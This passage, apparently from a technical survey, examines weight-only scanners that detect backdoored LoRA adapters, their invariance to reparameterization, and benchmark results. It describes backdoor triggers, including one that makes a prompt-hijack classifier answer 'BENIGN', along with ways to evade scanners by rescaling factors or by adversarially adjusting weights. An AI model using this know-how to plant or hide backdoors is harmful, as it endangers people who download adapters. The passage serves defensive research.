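| α multiplied by 100, B divided by 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.24 |

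All three scanners would have passed a test that used only rotations. The scanner that measures ‖BA‖ also passes for every M, and only the last two rows show that it leaves out the scale.

For a scanner that ends in logistic regression, an evaluation should report the change in the logit z as well as in the final score, because the score can hide a strong dependence on the factors. For example, a rise in z from 5 to 10 moves the score only from 0.993 to 0.99995. AUROC is a poor substitute for either number because it stays the same when a transformation raises every score by the same amount, even though many benign adapters may now cross the alarm threshold.

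Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, which is conclusive. If no label changes among 100 independent adapters, the true rate of label changes for similar adapters could still be about 3%. Random draws also underestimate what an attacker could do by searching for the worst M. A developer can run such a search too, starting from the draws that changed the score most.

### Telling dependence from rounding

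Even an invariant scanner will give slightly different scores after a transformation because of rounding. The simplest way to check invariance is to convert the stored factors to 64-bit numbers, apply M, and score the result, staying in 64-bit throughout. For moderate condition numbers, the remaining error is tiny, so a visible change in score almost certainly means that the scanner depends on the choice of factors.

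The developer can also compare scores in 16-bit and 32-bit floating point. Rounding errors are about 8,000 times smaller in 32-bit, so a score change caused by rounding should shrink by about as much, while a change caused by the choice of factors should stay about the same. Sign changes and permutations are useful here because they don't round the factors at all.

The range of κ has to suit the storage format. At κ = 1,000, the worst-case error is about 0.01% of ‖B‖·‖A‖ in 32-bit storage. In bfloat16 it is eight times ‖B‖·‖A‖, so the transformation could destroy the adapter, and a changed score might then be correct. The test should therefore record the relative difference between the old and new updates, computed in 64-bit precision. To judge whether a score change is out of proportion to this difference, the developer can add random noise of the same size directly to the update and measure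 how much the score changes.

This comparison can be misleading for scanners that use a canonical form, because a tiny rounding error can flip the standard factors of an adapter near a tie. Higher precision makes these flips rarer but not smaller. They affect only the few adapters near a tie, whereas dependence on the raw factors usually affects nearly all adapters.

Han and colleagues published a test of this kind. They applied 30 random reparameterizations to the inputs of W2T, a network that predicts facial attributes and other properties of the training data. It is unclear whether anyone has published the same measurements for a backdoor scanner.

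## Published backdoor scanners checked for invariance

Four research projects have produced scanners that label an adapter from its weights alone, and nearly everything they measure is invariant to M. PEFTGuard, by Sun and colleagues, is a neural network that takes the updates as input. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes a few statistics of the attention updates in one layer. Its February version and its revision, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, differ enough to count as two scanners. Lelle tests 19 simple statistics of the whole adapter, and Pitzalis and colleagues summarize each attention head separately with a method called Z-PEFT.

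| Scanner | What it reads | Numbers per adapter | Invariant to every M |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | all entries of BA, usually for q and v in every layer | 1.07 billion | yes |
| Spectral detector, February | the sum of the four attention updates in layer 21 | 5 | yes |
| Spectral detector, revised | the four attention updates in layer 21, separately | 20 | yes |
| Lelle's statistics | sizes and spectra of BA, and the norms of B and A, in all modules | 19 | all except the log-ratio of the norms |
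| Z-PEFT | singular values of BA for each attention head in every layer | 49,152 | yes |

The counts for PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT are for Llama-2-7B. The verdicts in the last column come from the published formulas, and the code could differ from them.

### Which matrices PEFTGuard reads

Sun and colleagues derive PEFTGuard's input from the adapter's "weight matrices", which probably means the products BA rather than the separate factors B and A. The paper defines the adapter for each projection as Δ = BA and stacks these matrices from every layer. For Llama-2-7B the stack measures 64×4096×4096, whereas one factor of a rank-256 adapter measures 4096×256. This step is meant to give adapters of different ranks the same shape, and multiplying the factors does that.

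Pitzalis and colleagues ran PEFTGuard themselves and needed about 4 GiB for each rank-256 adapter in 32-bit numbers. Storing the 64 products of the adapter's factors would take exactly 4 GiB, while storing the factors would take 0.5 GiB.

PEFTGuard therefore gives every pair on an orbit the same score, apart from rounding. It resembles the dense-product model that Putterman and colleagues compared with GL-net, except that a convolutional layer shrinks the matrices before they reach the MLP. On adapters trained to sort news articles, Sun and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy with this layer, 89.3% when they replaced it with local maxima, and 50% when they replaced it with local averages. Averaging may have done so badly because positive and negative entries cancel.

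### Sums and slices of updates

The February version of the spectral detector adds up the updates to the query, key, value and output projections in layer 21. It then computes the largest singular value of the sum, the Frobenius norm, the share of the largest singular value, the entropy, and the kurtosis of the entries. Each of the four updates is a product that is invariant to its own M, so their sum and anything computed from it are also invariant.

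Adding the updates can still lose information. If the query update were diag(2, 1) and the value update −diag(2, 1), the sum would be zero even though both modules had changed. Addition also requires matrices of equal shape, but in Llama-3.2-3B, the base model of the February experiments, the key and value projections have a third as many outputs as the query projection. The February paper does not explain how their updates were added. The revision avoids both problems by computing the same five statistics for each projection separately.

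Z-PEFT goes the other way and computes the singular values of B_hA for each attention head, where B_h contains the head's rows of B. Let E_h be the matrix that selects those rows, so that B_h = E_hB. Selecting rows means multiplying from the left, and M multiplies from the right, so the order doesn't matter:

E_h(BM) = (E_hB)M = B_hM

The new slice times the new A is then B_hMM⁻¹A = B_hA, which is unchanged. In the 2×2 example, suppose each row of B is a head. The M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the first row from (2, 0) into (2, 2), which raises its length from 2 to 2.83. Multiplying the new row by the new A, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), gives (2·1 + 2·0, 2·(−1) + 2·1) = (2, 0), so the head's singular value is still 2. Slicing B by columns would not give an invariant result, because M mixes the columns.

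Pitzalis and colleagues describe each head by its eight largest singular values and eight summaries of size and concentration. They do this for the query update, the value update, and their sum. With 32 layers of 32 heads, that gives 49,152 features, which they feed to a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

### The one feature that depends on the factors

Lelle starts from four measurements of each module. Three depend only on BA: its Frobenius norm (normalized for the module's shape), the entropy of its singular values, and their participation ratio. The fourth is the log-ratio of the norms of B and A. Lelle's adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B each have 196 modules, seven in each of 28 layers. The 19 candidate features are averages, extremes, ratios and standard deviations of such measurements across the modules.

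Applying the same scale to every module shifts all the log-ratios, and therefore their average, by the same amount. This leaves their standard deviation unchanged, but an uploader can alter it by using a different scale in each module.

### The scale that the formulas leave out

All four projects define the update as BA, without the scale s. If their code does the same, the scanners are invariant to M but not to a change in α that the uploader offsets by rescaling B.

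Such a change multiplies PEFTGuard's entire input for a module by a constant and rescales the size features in the other scanners. Measures of concentration stay the same if the scanner computes them from one module at a time, but they can change if it sums modules first. Suppose the query product is diag(2, 0) and the value product is diag(0, 1), both with s = 1. Their sum is diag(2, 1), and the largest singular value's share of the total is 0.667. If the uploader then doubles α for the query module and halves its B, the model stays the same, but the sum becomes diag(1, 1) and the share falls to 0.5. This affects the February detector and the part of Z-PEFT that adds query and value updates, but not the share that the revised detector computes for each projection.

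Even if a scanner read the scale s, some thresholds would not carry over from one rank to another. Lelle trained adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32 with the other settings fixed, and measured how much the normalized norm of BA varied between modules. The best threshold at rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8, where three were poisoned, and every adapter at rank 32, where three were clean. Since α stayed at 16, s was 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. Multiplying the measurements by s would make the same threshold flag every adapter at rank 8 and none at rank 32. The size of a normal update depends on the rank even after correct scaling, so Lelle recommends a separate threshold for each rank.

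### PADBench and the tests on familiar attacks

To train and test PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters. Most of its sets contain 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters trained with one base model, one dataset, one attack and one variant of LoRA. The attacks named in the results below are:

- RIPPLES, which inserts a rare token such as "cf" or "tq"
- InsertSent, which inserts a fixed sentence
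- Syntactic, which rewrites the input with a particular sentence structure
- StyleBkd, which rewrites the input in a biblical style
- Alpaca, where the trigger is the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp" and the model responds with toxic text
- Hard, where the trigger is a sentence containing the words "Manchester United" and the response is again toxic

The first four occur in adapters for classifying film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG News), and the last two in adapters for following general instructions.

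When the test adapters come from the same source as the training adapters, every invariant scanner does well.

| Scanner | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | 11 pairs of dataset and attack, with a new classifier for each | 98.3% to 100% accuracy |
| Spectral detector, February | 50 benign, 50 poisoned (Llama-3.2-3B) | 97% accuracy |
| Spectral detector, revised | 50 benign, 50 poisoned for each of three base models | 100% accuracy |
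| Lelle's best statistic | 4 benign, 30 poisoned (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | AUROC 1.000 |
| Z-PEFT | new adapters from 23 configurations seen in training | AUROC 0.999 |

PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy on the Hard attack with only 100 training adapters. MNTD, an older method that runs the model on chosen inputs, reached 51% on the same attack.

The results for the spectral detector are harder to generalize. The February version raised one false alarm among 50 benign adapters and missed two of 50 poisoned ones. The revision used separate detectors for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and none made an error. But finding no errors among 50 benign adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%, or 600 false alarms per 10,000 benign uploads. The benign adapters in the February test also came from four of the datasets that supplied the reference adapters, so the test provides little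 evidence about benign adapters for unfamiliar tasks.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose layer 21 after comparing several layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, separation between the two groups scored 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. The score averages several measures, some of which come from the model's activations rather than its weights. Rank affected the score less than layer did, with scores of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. These later measurements give little support to the February paper's argument that a backdoor would blend into the noise at rank 32.

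These comparisons refer to "finetuned" and "non-finetuned" layers, and in the February setup all adapters "target layer 21". The test adapters therefore seem to have changed only the layer that the detector reads. An ordinary adapter changes every layer, and an attacker could keep the backdoor out of layer 21.

The revision also looked for the attacker's chosen word, "HACKED", in the leading output direction of one update. It ranked tokens by prominence, with 1 the most prominent and 21 meaning absent from the top 20. "HACK"-like tokens had an average rank of 21.0 in benign adapters. In poisoned adapters, the average was 20.35 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 4.75 at 5%. So this check can expose the attacker's output in a strongly poisoned adapter, but it nearly always misses a weakly poisoned one.

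### How the log-ratio compared with invariant features

Lelle's adapters classify user prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a language model. The poisoned ones output "BENIGN" whenever the prompt begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle added 15 to 24 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, repeated the training with three random seeds, and later tested two other base models. The table gives the AUROC of several features, each scored in the direction Lelle reports (higher or lower in poisoned adapters).

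| Feature | Invariant | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of normalized norms | yes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Mean norm, MLP modules | yes | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, all modules | yes | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Mean entropy, MLP modules | yes | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Mean log-ratio of B and A norms | no | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
| Adapters tested (clean + poisoned) | | 4 + 30 | 4 + 19 | 3 + 3 |

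On unaltered files, the log-ratio did fairly well, though slightly worse than the best invariant features. This fits the earlier analysis of training, since Lelle used the same recipe for every adapter, which made the log-ratio an indirect measure of the update's size. It would no longer measure that size on a public hub, where recipes differ and uploaders can rescale the factors.

The perfect scores on Llama-3.2-1B are weak evidence for any feature. With three adapters in each group, a feature unrelated to backdoors would separate them perfectly one time in ten, counting either direction, so about two of 19 unrelated features would do so by luck. The result on Qwen2.5-1.5B is much less likely to be luck, because four adapters chosen at random from 34 would have the four lowest values only one time in 46,376. But the highest clean value (1.052, in units of 0.0001) was only 1% below the lowest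 poisoned value (1.062). Even with only four clean adapters, the clean values spanned 0.028, almost three times that gap.

How well the invariant features detected poisoning depended heavily on the base model. Qwen2.5-7B has the same number of modules as the smaller Qwen, yet none of the 19 features exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on it. The random seed was the cause, as every adapter trained with seed 42 had a larger spread of norms than every adapter trained with seed 1, whether or not it was poisoned. Poisoning shifted the spread by 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only 0.26 on the larger one.

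To reduce this noise, Lelle suggests comparing an adapter with several clean ones for the same base model, or combining the norms of individual projections, but has not tested either.

Lelle's results also conflict with the theory behind the spectral detector, which predicts that a backdoor concentrates the update in a few directions. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, most concentration measures had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.78, although entropy in the MLP modules scored higher. The backdoor showed up mainly as slightly larger updates. The difference may come from the tasks, because teaching a model to print "HACKED" requires a new output, whereas Lelle's backdoor only redirects the model to one of the two answers it already gives.

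### Transfer to attacks missing from the training set

A hub cannot expect attackers to use the attacks its scanner was trained on, so Pitzalis and colleagues trained scanners on some of the AG News attacks in PADBench and tested them on others. They compared Z-PEFT with PEFTGuard and the February version of the spectral detector. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Test | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | February spectral method |
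|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one attack, test on another (12 pairs) | 0.872 | 0.815 | 0.479 |
| Train on three attacks, test on the fourth (4 tests) | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

The averages in the first row combine very different scores. Z-PEFT reached 0.996 when trained on StyleBkd and tested on Syntactic, but only 0.601 when trained on Syntactic and tested on RIPPLES. StyleBkd, which rewrites a sentence's style, and Syntactic, which rewrites its structure, are similar attacks. Sun and colleagues found that PEFTGuard also transfers well from Syntactic to StyleBkd, with an AUROC of 0.986, but less well in the opposite direction, with 0.849. The PEFTGuard scores in this comparison match those Sun and colleagues published, but the table of individual pairs appears to swap PEFTGuard's training and test attacks. Swapping them back does not change the average, and Z-PEFT still leads in eight of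 the twelve pairs.

PEFTGuard would probably have scored higher than the 0.840 in the second row with more training. The training set for these tests contained 850 adapters, whose products would fill 3.3 TiB of memory, so Pitzalis and colleagues loaded them from disk one batch at a time. They stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data, whereas Z-PEFT finished in 31 minutes.

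Sun and colleagues had already run the same kind of test with a more elaborate procedure. They trained several classifiers with a loss that pulls adapters with the same label together, then averaged the classifiers' weights. On the attack left out of training, this version scored between 0.922 and 0.993. Its average of 0.963 is higher than Z-PEFT's 0.943, although the two teams may have divided the adapters differently. The evidence that Z-PEFT is more accurate is therefore weak, though there is strong evidence that it needs less computation.

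New attacks do not explain the February spectral method's failure, because even when its training and test adapters came from the same attack, its AUROC was only 0.452 on RIPPLES, 0.413 on Syntactic and 0.640 on StyleBkd. Five numbers from layer 21 evidently do not separate these adapters. The test was also harsh, because the method's designers had chosen layer 21 for a different base model, and most PADBench adapters update only q and v, which left out two of the four matrices in the sum. These results do not cover the revised version, which keeps the projections separate.

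Training on more kinds of attack helped in some cases and hurt in others. Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and LoRA variants, leaving out one setting at a time. It scored 0.998 on StyleBkd but only 0.878 on Syntactic, where it had scored 0.996 after training on StyleBkd alone. The lowest score was 0.635, on the Alpaca attack, even though the training mixture contained the Hard attack, which uses similar instruction data and the same toxic responses. Z-PEFT had scored 1.000 on new Alpaca adapters when its training set included other Alpaca adapters, so the features contain the necessary information, but the classifier could not learn how to use it from the other attacks.

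The four AG News attacks share one set of 250 benign adapters, so a test on an unseen attack adds new backdoored adapters but no new kind of benign adapter. This makes all of these tests easier than scanning a real hub, where unfamiliar benign adapters would cause many false alarms.

### AdaLoRA and the reversed ranking

PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT transfer well between ranks and between most variants of LoRA. After training on rank-256 LoRA adapters, PEFTGuard was at least 96% accurate at every rank from 8 to 2048, and at least 99% accurate on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. Z-PEFT did about as well when its training data left out one rank or one of these variants.

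AdaLoRA was the exception. When it was missing from the training set, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.263 and PEFTGuard 0.000. An AUROC of zero means that every benign adapter scored above every backdoored one. Inverting PEFTGuard's scores would have separated the two perfectly, but a defender couldn't know to do that without labelled AdaLoRA adapters.

The PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT teams both suspect the cause is that AdaLoRA shifts rank between modules during training, which gives its updates a different structure. The factorization cannot be the cause, because although AdaLoRA stores three matrices instead of two, PEFTGuard uses their product and Z-PEFT uses the product's singular values. Neither scanner's result depends on how the file divides the update. The AdaLoRA adapters' rank of 8 is not the cause either, since both scanners handle LoRA adapters of that rank.

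The AdaLoRA backdoors rarely work. Sun and colleagues report that the trigger succeeds in only 11.2% of attempts, compared with 92.6% for the main set of LoRA adapters with the same attack. Yet both scanners separate the two AdaLoRA groups perfectly after training on examples of them. They may be detecting traces of the poisoned training data whether or not the backdoor works. If so, a high score would be poor evidence that an adapter is dangerous, though a hub might well want to flag adapters trained on poisoned data anyway.

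### Where to set the alarm

On unfamiliar attacks, a scanner's threshold often fails even when its ranking of adapters is still good. Sun and colleagues trained one version of PEFTGuard on InsertSent and StyleBkd and tested it on Syntactic. Its AUROC was 0.973, but its accuracy was 59%. The backdoored adapters nearly always scored above the benign ones, but the threshold set on the training attacks didn't separate the two groups well. With a single training attack, accuracy was exactly 50% in six of the twelve pairs of training and test attacks, the same as a scanner would get on a balanced test by giving every adapter the same label.

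Z-PEFT's published accuracies do not show whether it has this problem. Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold from the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If there are 50, they flag the 50 adapters with the highest scores. This is a fair way to measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, and they explain that it does not measure accuracy in deployment. A hub does not know how many of its uploads are backdoored. Z-PEFT's accuracy of 93% on the unseen InsertSent attack is therefore not comparable with PEFTGuard's 50% to 61% on the same attack after training on one other attack.

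### Modules that the scanners do not read

Most PADBench adapters update only the query and value projections. A few sets cover the key projection or all four attention projections, and PEFTGuard reached 100% accuracy on those after separate training. None of the language-model sets includes MLP updates. The spectral detector also uses only the attention projections.

Lelle found that a backdoor can act mainly through the MLP. In one poisoned adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the trigger worked on 73.3% of 30 prompts. Lelle then replaced the outputs of one projection, in four consecutive layers, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the MLP's down projection in layers 18 to 21 cut the success rate to 3.3%, while replacing the value projection never brought it below 46.7%. The experiment covers only one pair of adapters, and poisoning also slightly enlarged the attention updates. But if backdoors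 in fully adapted models usually act through the MLP, a scanner that reads only q and v would have to rely on side effects in those projections.

### Attackers who change the update

Reparameterization gives an attacker nothing against PEFTGuard, so the attacker has to change the update itself. Sun and colleagues tested this with film-review adapters. Adding random noise never fooled the scanner, even at levels that ruined the adapter. A better-informed attacker, who trained a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data and adjusted the adapter step by step to lower the copy's score, did much better:

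| Limit on the adjustment | Adapters that evaded PEFTGuard | Accuracy on clean inputs | Success of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None made | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |

In the third row, two thirds of the adapters pass the scanner, ordinary users notice no loss of accuracy, and the trigger still works about four times in five on average. Sun and colleagues conclude that the attacker sacrifices a great deal to evade detection, but these results suggest the sacrifice is smaller. The attacker also did not need to retrain the adapter to evade the scanner, and such retraining might preserve more of the backdoor. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to their scanner, and both name this as a limitation.

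### Invariance and transfer

All three scanners compared by Pitzalis and colleagues are invariant to M, so invariance cannot explain why their average AUROCs on unseen attacks range from 0.468 to 0.943. The scanners differ in how much of the update they keep, how they summarize it, and how long they were trained.

An invariant scanner gives every adapter on an orbit the same score, but invariance doesn't constrain how scores on different orbits relate. A new attack, base model, training method or random seed produces a different update, on a different orbit. PEFTGuard's AdaLoRA result is the extreme case, in which an invariant scanner ranked every benign adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

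Poisoning shifted the revised spectral detector's statistics within each model family, but the family affected them more. For each of 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged the five statistics over all modules and standardized the results. The average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same base model and −0.154 between adapters for different base models. The researchers therefore require labelled adapters for every new base model.

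A detector that runs the model is invariant because no M changes the model's outputs. Lelle built one that puts about 40 phrases in front of test prompts and looks for any that change the answers. With thresholds from Qwen2.5-1.5B, it correctly classified all seven adapters in a sample for Qwen2.5-7B and all four in a sample for Llama-3.2-1B, which is better than any of the weight statistics did across base models. But when Lelle switched to a trigger that resembled none of the phrases, the detector's main measure no longer separated poisoned adapters from a clean one.

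Invariance removes one source of error, the arbitrary choice of factors, and prevents an attack that would take an uploader almost no effort. Invariance alone does not enable a scanner to recognize a new attack, because that depends on which properties of the update the scanner measures and whether new backdoors share them.

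## Where the update itself is not unique

Two different updates to a single weight matrix always give different matrices, because the frozen base model fixes the input and output coordinates. But in some places a model multiplies two weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. A change to one can then cancel a change to the other, just as M⁻¹ cancels M inside a module. Two adapters with different updates can therefore produce models that compute the same function, and a scanner that is invariant to every M can still give them different scores.

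### Value and output projections

In an attention head, the value projection turns each input vector into a shorter vector, attention averages these vectors over positions, and the output projection turns the average into the head's contribution to the layer. Let V be the head's rows of the value matrix and O its columns of the output matrix. Averaging over positions does not mix coordinates, so V and O affect the result only through the product OV. For any invertible matrix G,

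(OG⁻¹)(GV) = OV

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats this product as the meaningful object for the same reason. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists one such freedom for every head. A head is a low-rank factorization with the head's dimension in place of r. In Llama-2-7B that dimension is 128, so G has 16,384 entries, compared with 256 for M at r = 16.

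An adapter cannot multiply the frozen value matrix V₀ by G, but it can add whatever produces the same result. If the original value update is ΔV, the new one is

ΔV′ = G(V₀ + ΔV) − V₀ = (G − I)V₀ + GΔV

and the new output update is O₀(G⁻¹ − I) + ΔO·G⁻¹. Suppose that V₀ and O₀ are both the 2×2 identity, ΔV = diag(1, 0) and ΔO = 0. The adapted product is diag(2, 1). With G = diag(0.5, 1), the new value update is zero and the new output update is diag(1, 0), which gives diag(2, 1) again. One adapter changes only the value projection and the other changes only the output projection, yet the model is the same. The norm of the value update is 1 in the first adapter and 0 in the second, so it is a property of the adapter and not of the model.

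Rank limits this freedom. The new value update has rank at most r + rank(G − I), and the same bound holds for the output update, because G⁻¹ − I has the same rank as G − I. Now let G cover all the heads of a layer, with one block per head. If G relates value updates of ranks r and r′, then (G − I)V₀ = ΔV′ − GΔV, so for a full-rank V₀, rank(G − I) is at most r + r′. G can therefore relate two rank-16 adapters only if rank(G − I) is at most 32. This rules out swapping two whole heads of Llama-2-7B, for which G − I has rank 128.

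This ambiguity also depends on which modules are adapted. If neither adapter changes the output projection, O₀G⁻¹ must equal O₀, so G must be the identity when O₀ has full rank. Most PADBench adapters change only the query and value projections, so the ambiguity does not arise among them, but it can arise among adapters that cover all seven projections.

Some base models restrict G further. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one value head, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that they must therefore all share one change of the value space. If the value projection has a frozen bias, G must generally also leave that bias unchanged.

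### Queries and keys under rotary encoding

The query and key projections, Q and K, also meet in a product. The attention score between inputs x and y is xᵀQᵀKy, apart from a constant factor, so replacing Q by HQ and K by H⁻ᵀK has no effect for any invertible H. Older models that add position information to the input keep this freedom. Llama and many other current models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. The score becomes

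xᵀQᵀRₙKy

where Rₙ is the rotation for two tokens n positions apart. H cancels only if it commutes with every Rₙ.

Suppose a head has one pair of coordinates, and H = diag(2, 1). At distance zero, R₀ is the identity and H cancels. At a distance where Rₙ is a quarter turn, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), H changes the matrix between Qᵀ and K to one with rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0), so the scores change. If H were a rotation of the pair, or scaled both coordinates equally, it would cancel at every distance.

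Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that this pattern is general. H can rotate and scale each pair separately, which leaves 128 free numbers in a 128-dimensional head instead of 16,384. *GaugeQuant* counts only the rotations, which account for 64 of the 128. Tran and colleagues also show that if the matrices have full rank and the heads have distinct, nonzero score matrices, the only other symmetries of an attention layer with RoPE are the free choice of G and the order of the heads.

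The rank formula for values also applies to queries, with H in place of G. Changing one pair adds 2 to the rank of H − I, because subtracting the identity from a 2×2 matrix that rotates and scales leaves a matrix of rank 0 or 2.

### What equivalent adapters have in common

A feature that ignores G can start from the head's product and subtract the base model's product:

D = (O₀ + ΔO)(V₀ + ΔV) − O₀V₀ = (O₀ + ΔO)ΔV + ΔO·V₀

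In the 2×2 example, D is diag(1, 0) for both adapters. In general, D has rank at most 2r when the value and output updates each have rank r, so a scanner can compute its singular values from thin factors and a 2r×2r core matrix. For one head of Llama-2-7B at r = 16, preparing those factors takes roughly 17 million multiplications and requires the base weights. If an adapter does not change the output projection, D is O₀ΔV, which measures how much of the value update reaches the rest of the model.

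By contrast, the singular values of each head's ΔV, which Z-PEFT uses, change when G changes. Even a rotation alters them, because it adds the term (G − I)V₀ to the update.

For queries and keys, let Qⱼ be the two rows of Q that belong to pair j, let Kⱼ be the corresponding two rows of K, and let J be a quarter turn. The products QⱼᵀKⱼ and QⱼᵀJKⱼ are invariant, and together they determine the score at every distance. The product QᵀK is also invariant but determines only the scores at distance zero. In the example with H = diag(2, 1), it would be the same for two models that behave differently.

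The MLP has a smaller version of the same symmetry. In a gated MLP, the model multiplies each neuron's up-projection output by a gate value before passing it to the down projection. Doubling a neuron's row of the up matrix and halving its column of the down matrix therefore leaves the MLP's output unchanged. The table compares these symmetries for Llama-2-7B.

| Matrices | Changes that cancel | Free numbers | What survives |
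|---|---|---|---|
| B and A, one module at r = 16 | any M | 256 | BA |
| Value and output, one head | any G | 16,384 | OV |
| Query and key with RoPE, one head | a rotation and a scale per pair | 128 | QⱼᵀKⱼ and QⱼᵀJKⱼ for each pair |
| Up and down, one MLP neuron | one scale | 1 | the down column times the up row |

An adapter can vary the free numbers in the last three rows only as far as its rank and choice of modules allow. Reordering heads or neurons also preserves the model's function. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) combines these reorderings with the attention symmetries into one group for a whole transformer.

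Another symmetry is rotation of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates this vector and undoes the rotation in every matrix that reads it. To apply this rotation, an adapter would have to change the embeddings and every module connected to the stream, so this symmetry matters mainly for whole models.

No list of these symmetries is known to be complete. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) mentions further scaling and sign changes that its symmetry group leaves out, and Tran and colleagues know of no full characterization of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. A scanner can be invariant to every symmetry in the table and still give different scores to two adapters that define the same model.

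### Model fingerprints built from products

Researchers who trace stolen language models have already had to deal with these symmetries. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *HuRef* that a model's weights, treated as one long vector, keep nearly the same direction through later training, while the weights of independently trained models point in unrelated directions. But someone who copies a model can change that direction without affecting the output, for example by applying G to the value and output projections. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the raw weights with three invariant terms, built from matrix products in which such changes cancel. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), the terms come from the attention and feed-forward projections.

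Unlike the per-head difference D, HuRef's terms describe a whole model instead of its change from a base, and they include the embeddings of chosen input tokens. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, show that the choice of tokens can be abused. They searched for tokens that made two unrelated models look alike, and raised the similarity between Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without changing either model. Their own method uses only weights, and in the notation above it takes the singular values of QᵀK and the eigenvalues of QKᵀ.

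HuRef and SELF describe the query–key symmetry as if any invertible H were allowed, which is not true under RoPE. Their products are still invariant because they cancel more changes than necessary, but they can miss differences that depend on position. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the HuRef group, accounts for RoPE. For the embeddings, it covers only rescaling, reordering and sign flips, whereas QuaRot allows any rotation because it first moves the normalization layers' scale factors into the neighbouring matrices.

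In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), a fingerprint adapted from HuRef's terms perfectly separated related from unrelated models on 29 pairs. The AWM paper reports that HuRef performs less well after a model has had extensive further training.

This success does not carry over to backdoor detection, because a good fingerprint should barely change during fine-tuning. In SELF's tests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B was only 0.82 away from its base model, while the unrelated models were more than 34 away. A backdoored adapter and a benign one would probably both match their base model. A backdoor scanner has to measure the small difference that a fingerprint ignores, which is why D subtracts the base product. SELF also leaves out the value and output projections because fine-tuning tends to change them more, which would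 be a reason for a scanner to include them.

### Input directions that the model hardly uses

Two updates can also be equivalent because they differ only on inputs that never occur. LayerNorm, the normalization layer in GPT-2, subtracts the average from each vector, so the entries of its output add up to zero, leaving aside its learned scale and shift. An update that depends only on the sum of the entries therefore has no effect, however large its norm. In models like Llama, whose normalization does not subtract the average, there are usually only directions along which inputs rarely have a component or have a small one. Updates that differ only along those directions are nearly, but not exactly, equivalent.

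A scanner can allow for this by weighting the update by the inputs. Let Γ be the average of xxᵀ over real inputs to the module, which is their covariance matrix if they average to zero. The average squared size of the adapter's contribution is then

average of ‖ΔWx‖² = trace(ΔW Γ ΔWᵀ) = s² · trace(BᵀB · AΓAᵀ)

M cancels here just as it does in BᵀB·AAᵀ. The scanner also needs activations, which a hub can collect by running the base model once on sample text. For Llama-2-7B, storing Γ in 32-bit numbers takes 67MB per layer for the query, key and value projections, which share their inputs, and 485MB per layer for the MLP's down projection. These matrices are only approximate for a particular adapter, because changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones. Measuring the exact inputs would require running the adapted model.

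The weighted measure better reflects what the adapter does on typical text, but this can be a drawback when looking for backdoors. Suppose the second input coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability, while the first is 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise. Then Γ = diag(0.01, 1).

| Update | Norm | Input-weighted norm | Change in the first output on the rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.02 | 20 |
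| diag(1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.00 | 10 |

The two updates have the same singular values. After weighting, the first looks half as large as the second, although the first responds twice as strongly to the rare token. If that token is a backdoor trigger, the weighting hides evidence of the backdoor. Since the sample text may not include the trigger, it would be safer to use weighted features alongside the unweighted ones than in place of them.

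Experiments on removing backdoors also suggest that input directions matter. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied the reverse situation, in which the base model has the backdoor and the developer trains an adapter on clean data to remove it. This usually fails, which they attribute partly to the updates being small and partly to their directions, which align weakly with the clean task and overlap with trigger-sensitive directions. They did not test whether such alignment identifies a backdoored adapter.

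### How much invariance a hub needs

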